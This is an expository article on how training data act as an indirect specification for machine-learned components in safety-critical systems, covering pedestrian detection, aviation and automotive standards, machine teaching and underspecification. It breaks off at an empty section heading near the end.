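# Designing training data as an indirect specification for learned models

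## How a learned model gets its behaviour

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer calculates part of the program from examples. Programmers write each rule of ordinary software themselves. With machine learning, engineers choose a general formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and gather examples of inputs together with the outputs they want. They then run a procedure that adjusts the parameters until the formula reproduces the examples well. The finished formula is a learned model. Engineers don't set its parameters by hand, but they influence what it will do by choosing the examples, or training data. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) therefore describes training data as a large, indirect part of a model's design specification. The three researchers, all at the car-parts maker DENSO, knew of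 no standard or widely accepted process for designing such data.

### From examples to parameters

A simple pedestrian detector for a car takes a camera image of something on the road and outputs the probability that it is a pedestrian and not a vehicle. If the probability is above some threshold, the car treats the object as a pedestrian. A person labels each training image with the correct answer, although a simulator can label simulated images. Learning from labelled examples is called supervised learning, which the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes as the prevalent method for building predictors from data.

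Training runs in small steps. The parameters start at arbitrary values, so the first outputs are worthless. The computer runs a small batch of images through the model and scores each output with a loss function, a formula that yields a large number for a bad output and a small one for a good output. A common choice is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct label: a p of 0.9 costs 0.11, a p of 0.1 costs 2.30. For each parameter the computer then works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. After that comes the next batch, and so on through the whole collection, usually several times. The quantity that this procedure pushes down is the average loss over the m training examples,

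R(w) = (1/m) · [ℓ(w, z₁) + ℓ(w, z₂) + … + ℓ(w, zₘ)],

where w stands for all the parameters together, zᵢ for the i-th image with its label, and ℓ for the loss. Nothing else about pedestrians enters the calculation. If the images contain no one with an umbrella, no term in the sum rewards the model for recognising umbrellas.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) documents the making of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator and that its makers say nobody should put in a real car. Its pedestrian detector has 191 layers and about 7.5 million parameters. The team used a published design unchanged and trained it from scratch in ten passes over the training images.

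### Training data and test data

A detector can have a low loss on its training images and still not be useful. For example, a program could store every training image with its label, return the stored label when it sees that image again, and answer "vehicle" to everything else. It would make no mistakes on the training images but would miss every pedestrian on the road. To catch such failures, engineers keep some labelled examples, called test data, out of training and try the finished model on them.

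Training error is the share of wrong outputs on the training data, and test error is the share of wrong outputs on the test data. The program with the stored answers has a training error of zero and a test error equal to the share of pedestrians among the test images. The error gap is test error minus training error. A small gap does not prove that a model is good. *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* (2022) points out that an untrained network can have a small gap and a very large error, because it does about equally badly on both sets.

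Training error measures how well the procedure has fitted the examples. Test error estimates how often the model will be wrong on new inputs, but the estimate is good only under two conditions.

The test data should have no influence on the model. Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* gives the working rule that developers may do anything with the training set but should use the test set only to rank models. In practice, engineers look at the test result, change something and test again, and after enough rounds they have fitted the model to the test data too. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, therefore ask for three separate sets: development data for building the model, internal test data for the developers' own checks, and verification data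 that have not influenced training. Borg and colleagues followed this scheme for SMIRK. The simulator offered only eight human figures, and rather than split the data at random, the team assigned each figure to only one set. The development data held two men and a woman, while the child and the construction worker appeared only in the verification data, so the final test showed how the detector handled figures it had not been trained on. Within the development data, the team also kept all frames of each video together, because neighbouring frames are so similar that a held-out image could otherwise be nearly a copy of a training image.

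The other condition is that the test data resemble the data the model will receive in use. Developers commonly split one dataset into training and test sets, which makes the two sets similar but does not show whether they resemble the data in real operation. Kuwajima and colleagues considered this a weakness and proposed that developers specify the test data, based on the expected operating environment, before collecting them.

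### Requirement, design and verification

Engineers who build systems whose failure can kill or injure people normally work in a fixed order that is older than machine learning. They write down what the system must do, then work out how to build it, then check the result against what they wrote. Diagrams often show this process as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and the matching checks going up the right.

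A requirements specification states what a component must do and under which conditions. According to *SWEBOK v4*, a reference guide to software engineering, a good requirement should, among other things, have only one interpretation and let people clearly demonstrate whether the product complies. A design specification states how a component is built to meet its requirements. Arthur and Gröner, in university course slides, describe the design phase as turning required functions into logical and mathematical processes (algorithms, flowcharts, diagrams), with each part of the design traceable to a requirement. Verification checks the product against its specification, and NASA's software handbook notes that the requirements are the basis for this check. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) distinguishes verification from validation, which checks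 whether the specified system was the right one to build. Writers on AI safety often use "specification" more broadly than engineers do. In CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of policy briefs, it means the whole task of conveying to a machine learning system what its designers want.

In ordinary software, a requirements specification lets the customer and developer agree on the product and gives testers something to test against. A design specification lets a colleague check the solution before anyone runs it, and helps an engineer who later finds a fault trace it to a particular decision.

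SMIRK includes a good example of ordinary software. Its radar measures the distance to an object and the speed at which the car is closing on it, and a short hand-written routine uses these to calculate the time to collision. If the result is under four seconds, the system passes the camera image to the pedestrian detector. At 70 km/h, the highest speed SMIRK was designed for, a car covers about 78 metres in four seconds, so a person standing on the road triggers this step at roughly that distance. Anyone can do this calculation on paper, and Borg and colleagues compared the four-second limit with braking distances at different speeds. If the limit turned out to be too short, a developer would only need to change one number.

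### The step that no one writes

The team began specifying the detector that receives the camera image in the same orderly way. The top requirement was that SMIRK brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. A hazard analysis identified two ways to fail, missing a pedestrian and braking for a "ghost". From there the team derived figures for the detector, partly borrowed from examples by Hawkins and colleagues: 93% accuracy for pedestrians within 80 metres, no more than 7% missed within 50 metres, and at most one false alarm per thousand images within 80 metres. These are proper requirements because a tester can show whether the detector meets them.

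SMIRK's pedestrian detector has no design that states how 360,960 pixels lead to the answer "pedestrian". *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) says that a component people can design in the usual way ideally has a clear input domain and a clear relation from input to output. Pedestrian detection has neither. Kuwajima and colleagues mention young and old people, people with bags and people with umbrellas, and the list has no natural end. Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what developers implicitly intend a component to do and the explicit requirements they can write for it. In ordinary software, a designer has to close that gap line by line, well or badly. The SMIRK team chose a network layout, kept its default settings, assembled the images and started the training, which set the network's 7.5 million values.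 One of the few numbers the team set itself was the confidence threshold of 0.448, above which the detector reports a pedestrian, and it chose even that from the detector's results on images.

Kuwajima and colleagues consider this lack of a design specification essential and unavoidable, because the models that perform well have more parameters than engineers could specify. Without a design specification, engineers cannot review the solution before running it or trace a parameter to a requirement. When the detector misses someone, there is no faulty line of code to correct, and retraining on slightly different data can change the model's outputs for any input. Engineers can still verify the model, but they have to depend more on verification than before. The National Academies note that mathematical proof methods do not scale to large networks, so engineers must rely on testing, which is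 limited by the quality of the test data.

### The conditions of use

Since both training and testing depend on data, it matters which situations the data cover and in what proportions. Kuwajima and colleagues illustrate this with a model that tells pedestrians from vehicles, as the detector above does. They divide the expected driving environment by weather and time of day and give each combination a share. Suppose that the engineers collect 10,000 training images in the same proportions:

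| Condition | Share | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| Fine day | 40% | 4,000 |
| Fine night | 30% | 3,000 |
| Rainy day | 20% | 2,000 |
| Rainy night | 10% | 1,000 |

Kuwajima and colleagues also attach a performance target to each condition, for instance that on fine days the model recognise 90% of pedestrians.

A slice is a group of inputs that share a property. The 1,000 rainy-night images form a slice, and so do the 4,000 images taken at night in any weather. Slices can overlap, and they can be much narrower than the categories in the table, as with images of pedestrians carrying umbrellas on rainy nights. To measure the error on a slice, engineers need to know which images belong to it. Some public driving data sets help by recording the weather, time of day and type of scene for their images.

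If e stands for the error on a slice, the four conditions combine into the overall error as follows:

overall error = 0.4 · e(fine day) + 0.3 · e(fine night) + 0.2 · e(rainy day) + 0.1 · e(rainy night).

If rainy nights make up a tenth of the test images, a detector that gets ten percentage points worse on them gets only one point worse overall. Average loss in training likewise weights each condition by its share of the images. The National Academies warn that learning methods tend to achieve low overall error by making more mistakes in rarer cases.

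The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system's makers intend it to work, such as the kinds of road, the weather, the time of day and the maximum speed. In the example, it includes fine and rainy weather by day and by night, but excludes snow. SMIRK's domain is far narrower, covering only clear weather, overhead sun, a rural single-lane road and at most one pedestrian. In 2019 Kuwajima and colleagues found no standard means of defining such an environment. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) cites two documents published since then for automated driving, the British Standards Institution's PAS 1883 (2020) and the international standard ISO 34503 (2023). A list of permitted conditions does not show how often each one occurs, so in the example the shares in the table provide that information.

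Those shares can be wrong, or become wrong. Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of inputs in the data and the mix in use. If the car goes on sale in a place where, in winter, rainy nights make up 40% of driving and the other three conditions 20% each, the error on rainy nights counts four times as much towards the total, even though the model's parameters and its error on each slice have not changed. The car is also still within its operational design domain. The National Academies give the medical example of an imaging system that developers train at a university hospital and then install in a hospital with a very different mix of patients. They also list as causes training data that miss part of the domain and simulated training images that differ from real ones. Kuwajima and colleagues add that the conditions of use tend to drift, so a data set that matched them at release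 may match them less well each year.

When tests or reports from the road show that the detector fails too often on some inputs, the engineers have no rule to edit, so they go back to the data. They look for what the failures have in common, say rain at night, collect or generate more labelled images of that kind, retrain on the enlarged set and test the new model. Kuwajima and colleagues describe this loop as the way engineers must design training data. Hawkins and colleagues allow for it in AMLAS, where a team whose model fails verification can return to the data, the training or the requirements. The National Academies want the loop to continue after release for systems in open surroundings, because new kinds of object keep appearing. In the example, adding 1,000 rainy-night images would raise the number of such images to 2,000 out of 11,000, or 18%, and would lower the share of the other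 three conditions without removing any of their images.

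## In what sense training data are a specification

When engineers respond to failures on rainy nights by adding rainy-night images, the images serve the same purpose as a corrected line in a design document for ordinary software. Researchers broadly agree on this, but they disagree about which engineering document the data replace and whether a set of examples can replace one at all. The question matters in practice because the rules for safety-critical software require different checks for requirements, designs and source code.

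### Requirement, design or source code

Kuwajima and colleagues propose a process, which they call a hypothesis, in which test data act as the requirements specification and training data, together with the training settings, act as the design specification. Developers specify the test data in advance and agree on them with whoever commissioned the model. Engineers then design training data that should make a model perform well on the test data. To verify the model, they run it on the test data and also check properties that test data cannot measure, such as whether slight noise in an image changes the answer.

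In ordinary engineering, designers read the requirements specification as closely as they can, but designers of a learned model should not do this with test data, which should have no influence on the model. Kuwajima and colleagues do not address this problem because, for simplicity, they leave out validation data, which developers use for checks during development. One solution is to keep the written description of the test data separate from the images. Designers can then know each driving condition's share of the data and its performance target without seeing the test images.

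Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, expresses a similar division formally. A specification is

S = (D, {mⱼ}, {τⱼ}),

where D is a set of evaluation data, each mⱼ measures some quality of the system, such as the share of pedestrians it misses, and τⱼ is the limit for that measure. Any system that stays within every limit on D is acceptable. Training data do not appear in S. Alenezi lists them among the parts of the system, along with the code, the model's parameters and the computing environment, which jointly determine behaviour. Many training sets can lead to an acceptable system, just as many designs can meet one requirement.

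DO-178C, a key safety standard for aircraft software, separates high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, from low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. Banks and Ashmore (2019), in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, call training data an abstract form of low-level requirements, because the data determine how the trained model behaves. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, replace the low-level requirements and the software architecture with the data, the network layout and the training settings, because a training program needs all three to produce a network without further information. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, built a system that finds and classifies airport signs in images from an aircraft's camera. They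 treated its data sets as high-level requirements and the trained networks as low-level requirements and design.

These labels affect how much checking a system gets. DO-178C sets fewer objectives for less critical software, and at level D, where a failure would have only minor effects, the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply. The same group's earlier *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) treats tracing a learned model's contents to requirements, as DO-178C demands, as impossible. Because the paper classes the model as low-level requirements, this problem has no effect at level D. If the group had followed Banks and Ashmore and classed the training data as low-level requirements, the level D exemption would have applied to the data instead.

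Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, compared training data to source code in his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*. A compiler turns source code into a program that a machine can run. In Karpathy's comparison, the data set and the network architecture are the source code, training is compilation, and the trained network is the compiled program. People who label data become programmers, and they correct failures in hard or rare cases by adding labelled examples of those cases.

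The comparison describes the daily work well, but training differs from compiling. Ordinary source code specifies what the program should do even with inputs its programmer never saw, and the compiler preserves those instructions. A data set gives answers only for the inputs it contains, so training has to supply the rest. *Data ex machina* (Boykis, 2017) quotes Karpathy as writing that engineers specify "some constraints" on the program they want and let a computer search for one that fits. "Constraints" is a more modest and more accurate term than "source code".

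*Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2019), an interview study with data scientists, uses the comparison with compiling and adds that training data need "specified and validated requirements like code". If that is right, something else has to state what the data should contain, so the data cannot be the whole specification.

### Examples and rules

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines how machine learning fits ISO 26262, the main safety standard for software in road vehicles. The standard assumes that engineers specify a component's behaviour completely and check each refinement against the specification before it. A training set breaks this assumption because it contains only some of the possible inputs. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) concludes that a training set is "not an adequate substitute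 for a specification".

Their main reason is that a specification can cover an unlimited number of cases. The rule that a pedestrian is less than eight feet tall applies to every future image, although the two researchers acknowledge that it is only very likely to hold. A thousand photographs of people under eight feet tall do not contain this rule, and a network trained on them may not follow it.

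Salay and Czarnecki want any specification of a learned component to describe a large, possibly infinite, set of cases in the abstract, to have a formal meaning, to let people grasp its limits by examining it, and to let a computer draw inferences from it. A training set has a formal meaning only as a list of inputs and outputs. Nobody can find the limits of "pedestrian" by looking through 10,000 images. A computer can count the rainy-night images if they are tagged for it, but if no image shows a person in a wheelchair, the computer cannot infer from the list whether such a person counts as a pedestrian.

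This is a strong objection to relying on data alone, but written rules have gaps too. Salay and Czarnecki suggest a rule that an object is a pedestrian if it has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing upright. The rule does not cover people in wheelchairs, and to apply it a computer would need definitions of "leg" and "torso", which are as hard to write as a definition of "pedestrian". The 2017 paper cites evidence that rules capture such human categories only partially and that people also need examples. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) also accepts that data may sometimes be the only way to specify what a component should do, and concludes that the data set must count as part of the system's specification.

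Salay and Czarnecki therefore ask for two written documents. One is the strongest partial specification of behaviour that engineers can produce. It may include invariants, which are changes to the input that should leave the output the same:

F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I,

where F is the detector and g might shift the picture one pixel to the right. The other document states what the data must cover, with better coverage of the inputs where a mistake would be more dangerous. If engineers can specify a function completely, such as detecting any obstacle within ten metres, Salay and Czarnecki would have them program it and not train a model at all.

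Data are distinct from requirements on data. A table that gives rainy nights a 10% share is a written requirement, while the 1,000 rainy-night images are data that meet it. Several works that call data a specification also ask for written data requirements. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) describes a data set as an "enumerated" version of the specification, but also calls for a separate specification of the data set and for engineers to validate every example before training. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* treats data as detailed requirements, but has engineers derive written data requirements from the larger system's requirements, including its operational design domain.

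### From choosing data to designing behaviour

Engineers can partly design a model's behaviour by choosing its training data, because training turns the data into behaviour. Their control is limited because they can't fully choose the data, and behaviour depends only partly on the data.

Engineers have the most control over the data when they use a simulator. Dmitriev and colleagues wrote their data requirements as lists: three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each for distance, camera height and sideways offset. They generated images in flight simulators and tagged them with the requirements they met. One of their tables covers 552 images, 72 of them with the afternoon tag and 48 with the snow tag. The six lists allow 1,296 combinations, so most have no image. The requirements did not demand every combination, but even short lists can quickly produce more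 combinations than a data set has images.

Outside a simulator, engineers often have to use whatever data they can get. Ashmore notes in *The importance of intent*, a 2019 University of York blog post, that data on some system failures may be difficult or even unethical to obtain. *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* describes a case in which people had entered data just to satisfy their organisation's incentive system, so the data did not reflect reality. Engineers who have to rely on available records may choose among them without knowing what the records measure.

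Training fits a model's behaviour to its training examples. Salay and colleagues call a trained model "correct by construction" with respect to its training set, within the limits of the model and the learning algorithm. For other inputs, the same data are consistent with more than one behaviour.

Besides the data, the network's structure and chance also influence the learned model. A convolutional network, a common type for images, can recognise a shape wherever it appears in the picture, and Salay and Czarnecki recommend choosing one when the specification requires that ability. The engineers then build part of the specification into the network's structure. Salay and colleagues point out that the same training set may produce a different model the next time, because training can settle on different parameter values.

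Kuwajima and colleagues respond by having engineers record these other influences alongside the training data, so that someone else can reproduce the training. The record includes the model's structure, its initial parameters, the learning rate (which controls how far each training step moves the parameters), other settings and the random number generator's seeds. Aravantinos and Diehl would add the software and hardware versions, so that the record and the data together determine exactly one network. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also describes training data and learning parameters together as the source of most, if not all, of a learned component's low-level functional requirements.

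Such a record makes training repeatable and lets engineers hold everything else constant while they change the data, but it does not explain the model's behaviour. Knowing that the random seed was 42, for example, does not tell an engineer how the detector treats people with umbrellas. If a different seed would have produced a detector that treats them differently, nobody designed that part of its behaviour, even if the record is complete.

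The conclusion also depends on what "design" means. Engineers can influence a model's behaviour on purpose by choosing its training data, but they can't calculate the effect in advance the way a bridge designer can for a thicker beam. An engineer who doubles the number of rainy-night images can expect fewer mistakes on rainy nights, but has to train and test the model to learn how many fewer, and whether new mistakes appear elsewhere. Aravantinos and Diehl accept that developers work by trial and error, and propose documenting the process by linking each new version of a network to the previous one and to the test result that justified the change. They admit that a developer could cheat by hiding the failed attempts and presenting the last version as the first.

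### Nine areas to check in training data

If training data contain requirements, engineers should check the data as they would check requirements. Banks and Ashmore start from seven checks that DO-178C applies to low-level requirements, such as accuracy, consistency and traceability. They turn these into nine areas where engineers need confidence in the training data.

They illustrate the areas with a fictional drone that must detect whether it has landed on an unprepared strip. The rough ground rules out the usual switch that senses weight on the wheels. Instead, a neural network uses the drone's vertical and horizontal acceleration, height and airspeed to classify it as in the air, on approach, landing or landed. The engineers record a light aircraft landing on various surfaces and in various conditions, then use the recordings to generate a larger synthetic dataset.

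| Area of confidence | What it means for the landing data |
|---|---|
| Relation to the intent of the high-level requirement | Recorded landings clearly relate to it, though unusual ones need a closer look. For synthetic landings, engineers need detailed knowledge of the drone and the generating tool. |
| No bias | The recordings cover only some of the conditions the drone could meet, and the generating tool can amplify the imbalance. |
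| Sufficiency | Engineers need variety as well as quantity. If some conditions have little data, they may restrict the drone's use until they can collect more. |
| Correct form and meaning | Simple tools can check the structure and range of values. Checking the meaning is harder and includes looking for data that an attacker has altered. |
| Normal and failure conditions | The data should include a landing where the altimeter wrongly reads 100 feet. They need not cover three sensors failing at once. |
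| Self-consistency | A very smooth landing on wet ground can produce readings like those of flight, yet have the label "landing". |
| Conformity to standards | Banks and Ashmore consider this unchanged from ordinary software. |
| Compatibility with the computer that will run the model | This is also unchanged. |
| Verifiability | This is largely unchanged, but direct verification may be impossible because the data aim at general behaviour. |

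The smooth landing shows that a problem in the data can come from outside the data. If the four measurements look the same in flight and during a smooth landing, adding more smooth landings to the data will not help the network distinguish the two. Banks and Ashmore suggest that engineers may have to redesign the system, for example by adding another sensor.

Banks and Ashmore derived the nine areas by reasoning from existing checks, and a fictional example cannot show how well they work in a real project. Each of the seven original checks has at least one counterpart among the nine areas. This shows that the areas omit none of the original checks, whereas Banks and Ashmore take it to suggest that the nine are necessary, though perhaps not sufficient. They deliberately leave aside how well the trained model implements the requirements, so a data set could do well in all nine areas and still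 produce a network that mistakes a landing for flight.

### What a written specification offers

One advantage of a written specification is that people can read what its writers intended. In the University of York post, Ashmore considers the rule that an aircraft's thrust reversers, which help it slow down after landing, should be available only on the ground. A designer might define "on the ground" as weight on both main wheels. Because a switch that senses the weight could break, the designer also accepts a signal from one switch if its wheel is turning fast enough. But an aircraft landing in a crosswind on a wet runway can have its weight on one side and its wheels sliding without turning, so it meets neither condition.

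A colleague can read these conditions and notice what is missing, but could not easily tell from a collection of recorded landings whether the engineers had included a sliding wheel on purpose, or had thought about it at all. Ashmore proposes writing down the important cases anyway, so that engineers can ask how the training data represent each one and how they will test it.

A written specification also lets developers trace each part of a program to the requirement it serves. Aravantinos and Diehl explain that in ordinary software, a trace may be just a comment above a piece of code that gives the requirement's number. Code that matches no requirement may be unnecessary or do something unwanted, and a requirement that matches no code may mean that someone forgot to implement it.

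Engineers can do part of this with data. Aravantinos and Diehl suggest dividing a broad requirement such as "urban" into smaller parts, such as one-way streets and roundabouts, and linking each image to a part. Dmitriev and colleagues made similar links with their tags. But tracing the data to the network's parameters fails. A program could, in theory, list the examples that most influenced a given parameter, but Aravantinos and Diehl consider this useless because nobody can interpret a single neuron. Dmitriev and colleagues analysed 23 certification objectives and justified five of them, including the one for tracing low-level to high-level requirements, by running two different networks and blocking the output when they disagreed. This can catch some errors, but it does not show which requirement any part of either network serves.

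Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much a missing specification matters by scoring the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262, giving more weight to those the standard recommends more strongly. Without a specification, only about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods applied, even for a model that people could understand. When there was a specification but people could not understand the model, 97% of the testing methods applied but only 26% of the verification methods. These percentages depend on the researchers' judgement of which methods apply. The results suggest that a better specification would help testing most, while many other checks would still require people to understand the model.

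Engineers can also change one part of ordinary software, such as SMIRK's four-second limit, without affecting the rest, whereas retraining a learned model can alter all of it. Kuwajima and colleagues describe this problem as "Change Anything Change Everything". Salay and colleagues write that two trained models can differ greatly in structure and still behave similarly. A detector retrained with extra rainy-night images may therefore work as well as before on fine days, but its engineers have to test it on fine days again to find out. To avoid such rework, Kuwajima and colleagues want systems that can meet new requirements without changing the model, and they suggest research into surrounding the model with rule-based safeguards.

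## How far a data set fixes what a model does

An engineer who adds rainy-night images to a training set can't calculate in advance what the retrained detector will do. Computer scientists have studied an ideal case in which a teacher can make this calculation, already knows how the model should behave, and picks the examples that will make it behave that way. *Machine Teaching* (Zhu, 2015) defines the task as finding the best training set for a given learning algorithm and target model. Ordinary machine learning is the reverse problem of finding an unknown model from given data.

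### A teacher who knows the answer

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, ask how many labelled examples such a teacher needs. They start from a set of inputs and a class C of candidate rules, each of which labels every input positive or negative. One of the rules is the target. A teaching sequence for the target is a list of labelled examples that the target fits and that every other rule in C gets wrong at least once. The learner only has to choose a rule that fits all the examples. Since just one such rule remains, any learner of this kind will find it. The teaching dimension is the number of examples that the hardest target in the class requires:

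TD(C) = the maximum, over all rules c in C, of the length of the shortest teaching sequence for c.

Suppose 100 points are numbered 1 to 100, and each rule labels all points from a certain position onwards as positive. There are 101 such rules, including the one that makes every point positive and the one that makes none positive. If the positive points start at 63, the teacher shows point 62 labelled "negative" and point 63 labelled "positive". A rule that starts earlier gets point 62 wrong, and a rule that starts later gets point 63 wrong, so these two examples fix the labels of all 100 points. Two examples also suffice for any other threshold between two points, and the two extreme rules need only one example each.

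A learner that chooses its own questions needs more examples. It can ask about a point near the middle, discard about half of the rules and repeat. Six yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 64 rules and seven can distinguish 128, so in the worst case it needs seven questions. A learner given random examples usually needs many more. If someone picked 50 of the 100 points at random and labelled them, they would include both 62 and 63 only about a quarter of the time. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) makes the same comparison for a threshold anywhere on a line from 0 to 1. To place the threshold to within 0.001, a learner needs on the order of 1,000 random examples, or about ten if it chooses the questions, while a teacher still needs only two.

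Other classes need nearly as few examples. Goldman and Kearns show that it takes 2 + 2d examples to fix a box-shaped region on a grid with d dimensions: two opposite corners as positives, and one negative just outside each face. With three measured quantities, such as distance, camera height and sideways offset, eight examples would fix the region.

A different class on the same 100 points has 101 rules. For each point there is a rule that only this point is positive, and one further rule makes no point positive. To teach "only point 37", the teacher only has to show point 37 as positive. To teach "none", the teacher has to show all 100 points, because each negative example rules out just one alternative. Goldman and Kearns prove that a class of |C| rules never needs more than |C| − 1 examples, so no class of 101 rules can be harder to teach than this one. Removing the rule "none" from the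 class lowers the teaching dimension from 100 to 1.

Both classes contain 101 rules, and "none" is about as simple as a rule can be, but it is hard to teach because the class contains many rules that differ from it at only one point. Engineers who want a detector with no isolated blind spots face a similar difficulty. If training could produce a detector that is right everywhere except on one odd kind of input, only an example of that kind is certain to rule out that detector.

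### What engineers lack

Engineers lack the teacher's exact knowledge of the target because they can't list the correct answer for every possible image. Zhu and colleagues consider a milder version of this problem, in which someone wants to extract information from web pages automatically. This person can recognise the right information and supply good examples of it, but can't write a model to find it.

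Engineers also lack a short list of candidate rules. A large network can represent so many rules that it can even fit labels assigned at random, and no practical data set eliminates all but one. The result then depends on which of the remaining rules the learning algorithm selects. Goldman and Kearns could ignore the algorithm because their examples ruled out every candidate but one.

Zhu and colleagues show how much the algorithm can matter with about the smallest model there is, a straight line y = θx with one parameter. Their learner uses ridge regression, which fits the examples while also keeping θ small. From a single example (x, y) it calculates

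θ = xy / (x² + λ),

where λ is a setting that controls how strongly the method favours small values. Suppose the target is θ = 1. At x = 1 the correct example is y = 1, but with λ = 1 the learner arrives at θ = 1/2. To get θ = 1, the teacher must supply y = 2, which is false. If λ is really 2 and the teacher doesn't know it, the same example gives θ = 2/3.

A training set can describe the wanted behaviour correctly and still not produce it, which complicates reading training data as a specification. Someone checking the labels against the target would reject y = 2, even though it is the only label at x = 1 that makes the model learn the target. Real networks have many more settings than λ, and nobody knows a formula for their combined effect.

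Even a teacher who knows everything may not find the shortest sequence. Goldman and Kearns show that finding it is NP-hard, which means no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Always choosing the example that eliminates the most remaining rules produces a sequence within a logarithmic factor of the shortest length, but this requires the list of rules, which engineers don't have.

A teacher who knows nothing about the algorithm can still supply data, measure how well the trained model does, and change the data. Zhu and colleagues call this the model-free approach, and it closely resembles the engineers' loop of finding failures, adding examples and retraining. The target affects this loop only through the measurement, usually the error on evaluation data, so two models with the same score count as equally good even if they behave very differently on other data.

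### Behaviour that the data leave open

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) study how differently such models can behave. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. Details that nobody meant to be important, such as the random numbers from which training starts, then determine which of these models it returns.

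D'Amour and colleagues begin with a standard epidemic model that has two unknowns, the rate β at which infected people pass on the disease and the number of days D for which they remain infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does β = 0.4 with D = 5. The two versions fit the early data equally well, but if the outbreak runs its course, the first predicts a peak of about 30% of the population infected at once and the second about 15%. D'Amour and colleagues found equally good fits whose predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude. More case counts from the same early weeks would not help, so they suggest using outside knowledge, such as medical data on how long patients stay infectious.

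For their main experiments, they trained the same model repeatedly, changing only minor details such as the random seed, and then ran stress tests, which check a particular aspect of behaviour on specially chosen inputs. In one experiment they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection. They also took BiT, a larger classifier already trained on a much bigger collection, and fine-tuned 30 copies, which means training them further on a smaller data set. The stress tests used ImageNet pictures with strong artificial damage, and ObjectNet, a separate set of photographs showing familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

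| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Although damaged images are already known to lower average accuracy, underspecification shows up in how much the copies differ from one another. The copies of ResNet-50 had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary images, but their accuracy varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated ones. D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between the copies' scores on ordinary images and their scores on damaged ones, so a developer could not have used the ordinary scores to pick out the better copies. The extra spread depended on the test and was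 small for brightness and ObjectNet. The damage was also at the highest level that the benchmark offers, so milder damage might separate the copies less.

Models with equal accuracy can give different answers, even on ordinary images. Two copies of ResNet-50 with about the same accuracy gave different answers for 16% of the standard test pictures. On ObjectNet, they disagreed on half of the pictures.

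The same method gave results in medicine that matter more directly, though some are weaker. The performance of ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in diabetics varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. The new camera supplied only 287 test images, against 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical check suggested that the smaller sample alone was unlikely to explain the extra variation (p = 0.007). Ten copies of a skin-disease model also varied in accuracy within particular skin types. This variation could easily have been chance for most skin types but probably wasn't for one (p = 0.03), and the group describe these results as exploratory.

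Researchers trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model, to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The researchers then tested how closely each version's association of occupations with "he" or "she" followed the actual share of women in those occupations. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and had little to do with accuracy. So the training data allowed the models to rely on gender stereotypes but did not require it, and how far each version did so depended partly on the random seed.

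Failures from underspecification differ from those that the training data favor. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink helped predict cancer in the training images, so a model that ignored it would have scored worse. Engineers have to remove such a clue or collect different data. With underspecification, a model without the fault can score just as well, and engineers need a way to select it.

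D'Amour and colleagues therefore propose adding criteria for choosing among models with equal scores. One of their examples is a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records. Copies of it relied to different degrees on the time of day and on which blood tests doctors had ordered, both of which depend on a hospital's routines. In a preliminary experiment, the group added the requirement that predictions not depend on the time stamp, by removing time stamps from the records. The model did as well as before on the standard test. The researchers had to think of this requirement themselves, and nothing in the data indicated that it was missing.

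For engineers who treat test data as the requirements specification, a stress test amounts to an additional requirement. They have to repeat it after each retraining because, as D'Amour and colleagues stress, a result describes one trained model, not the design or algorithm behind it. These researchers varied little besides the random seed, and they expect that changing other routine choices would reveal still more variation.

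### Behaviour that nobody asked for

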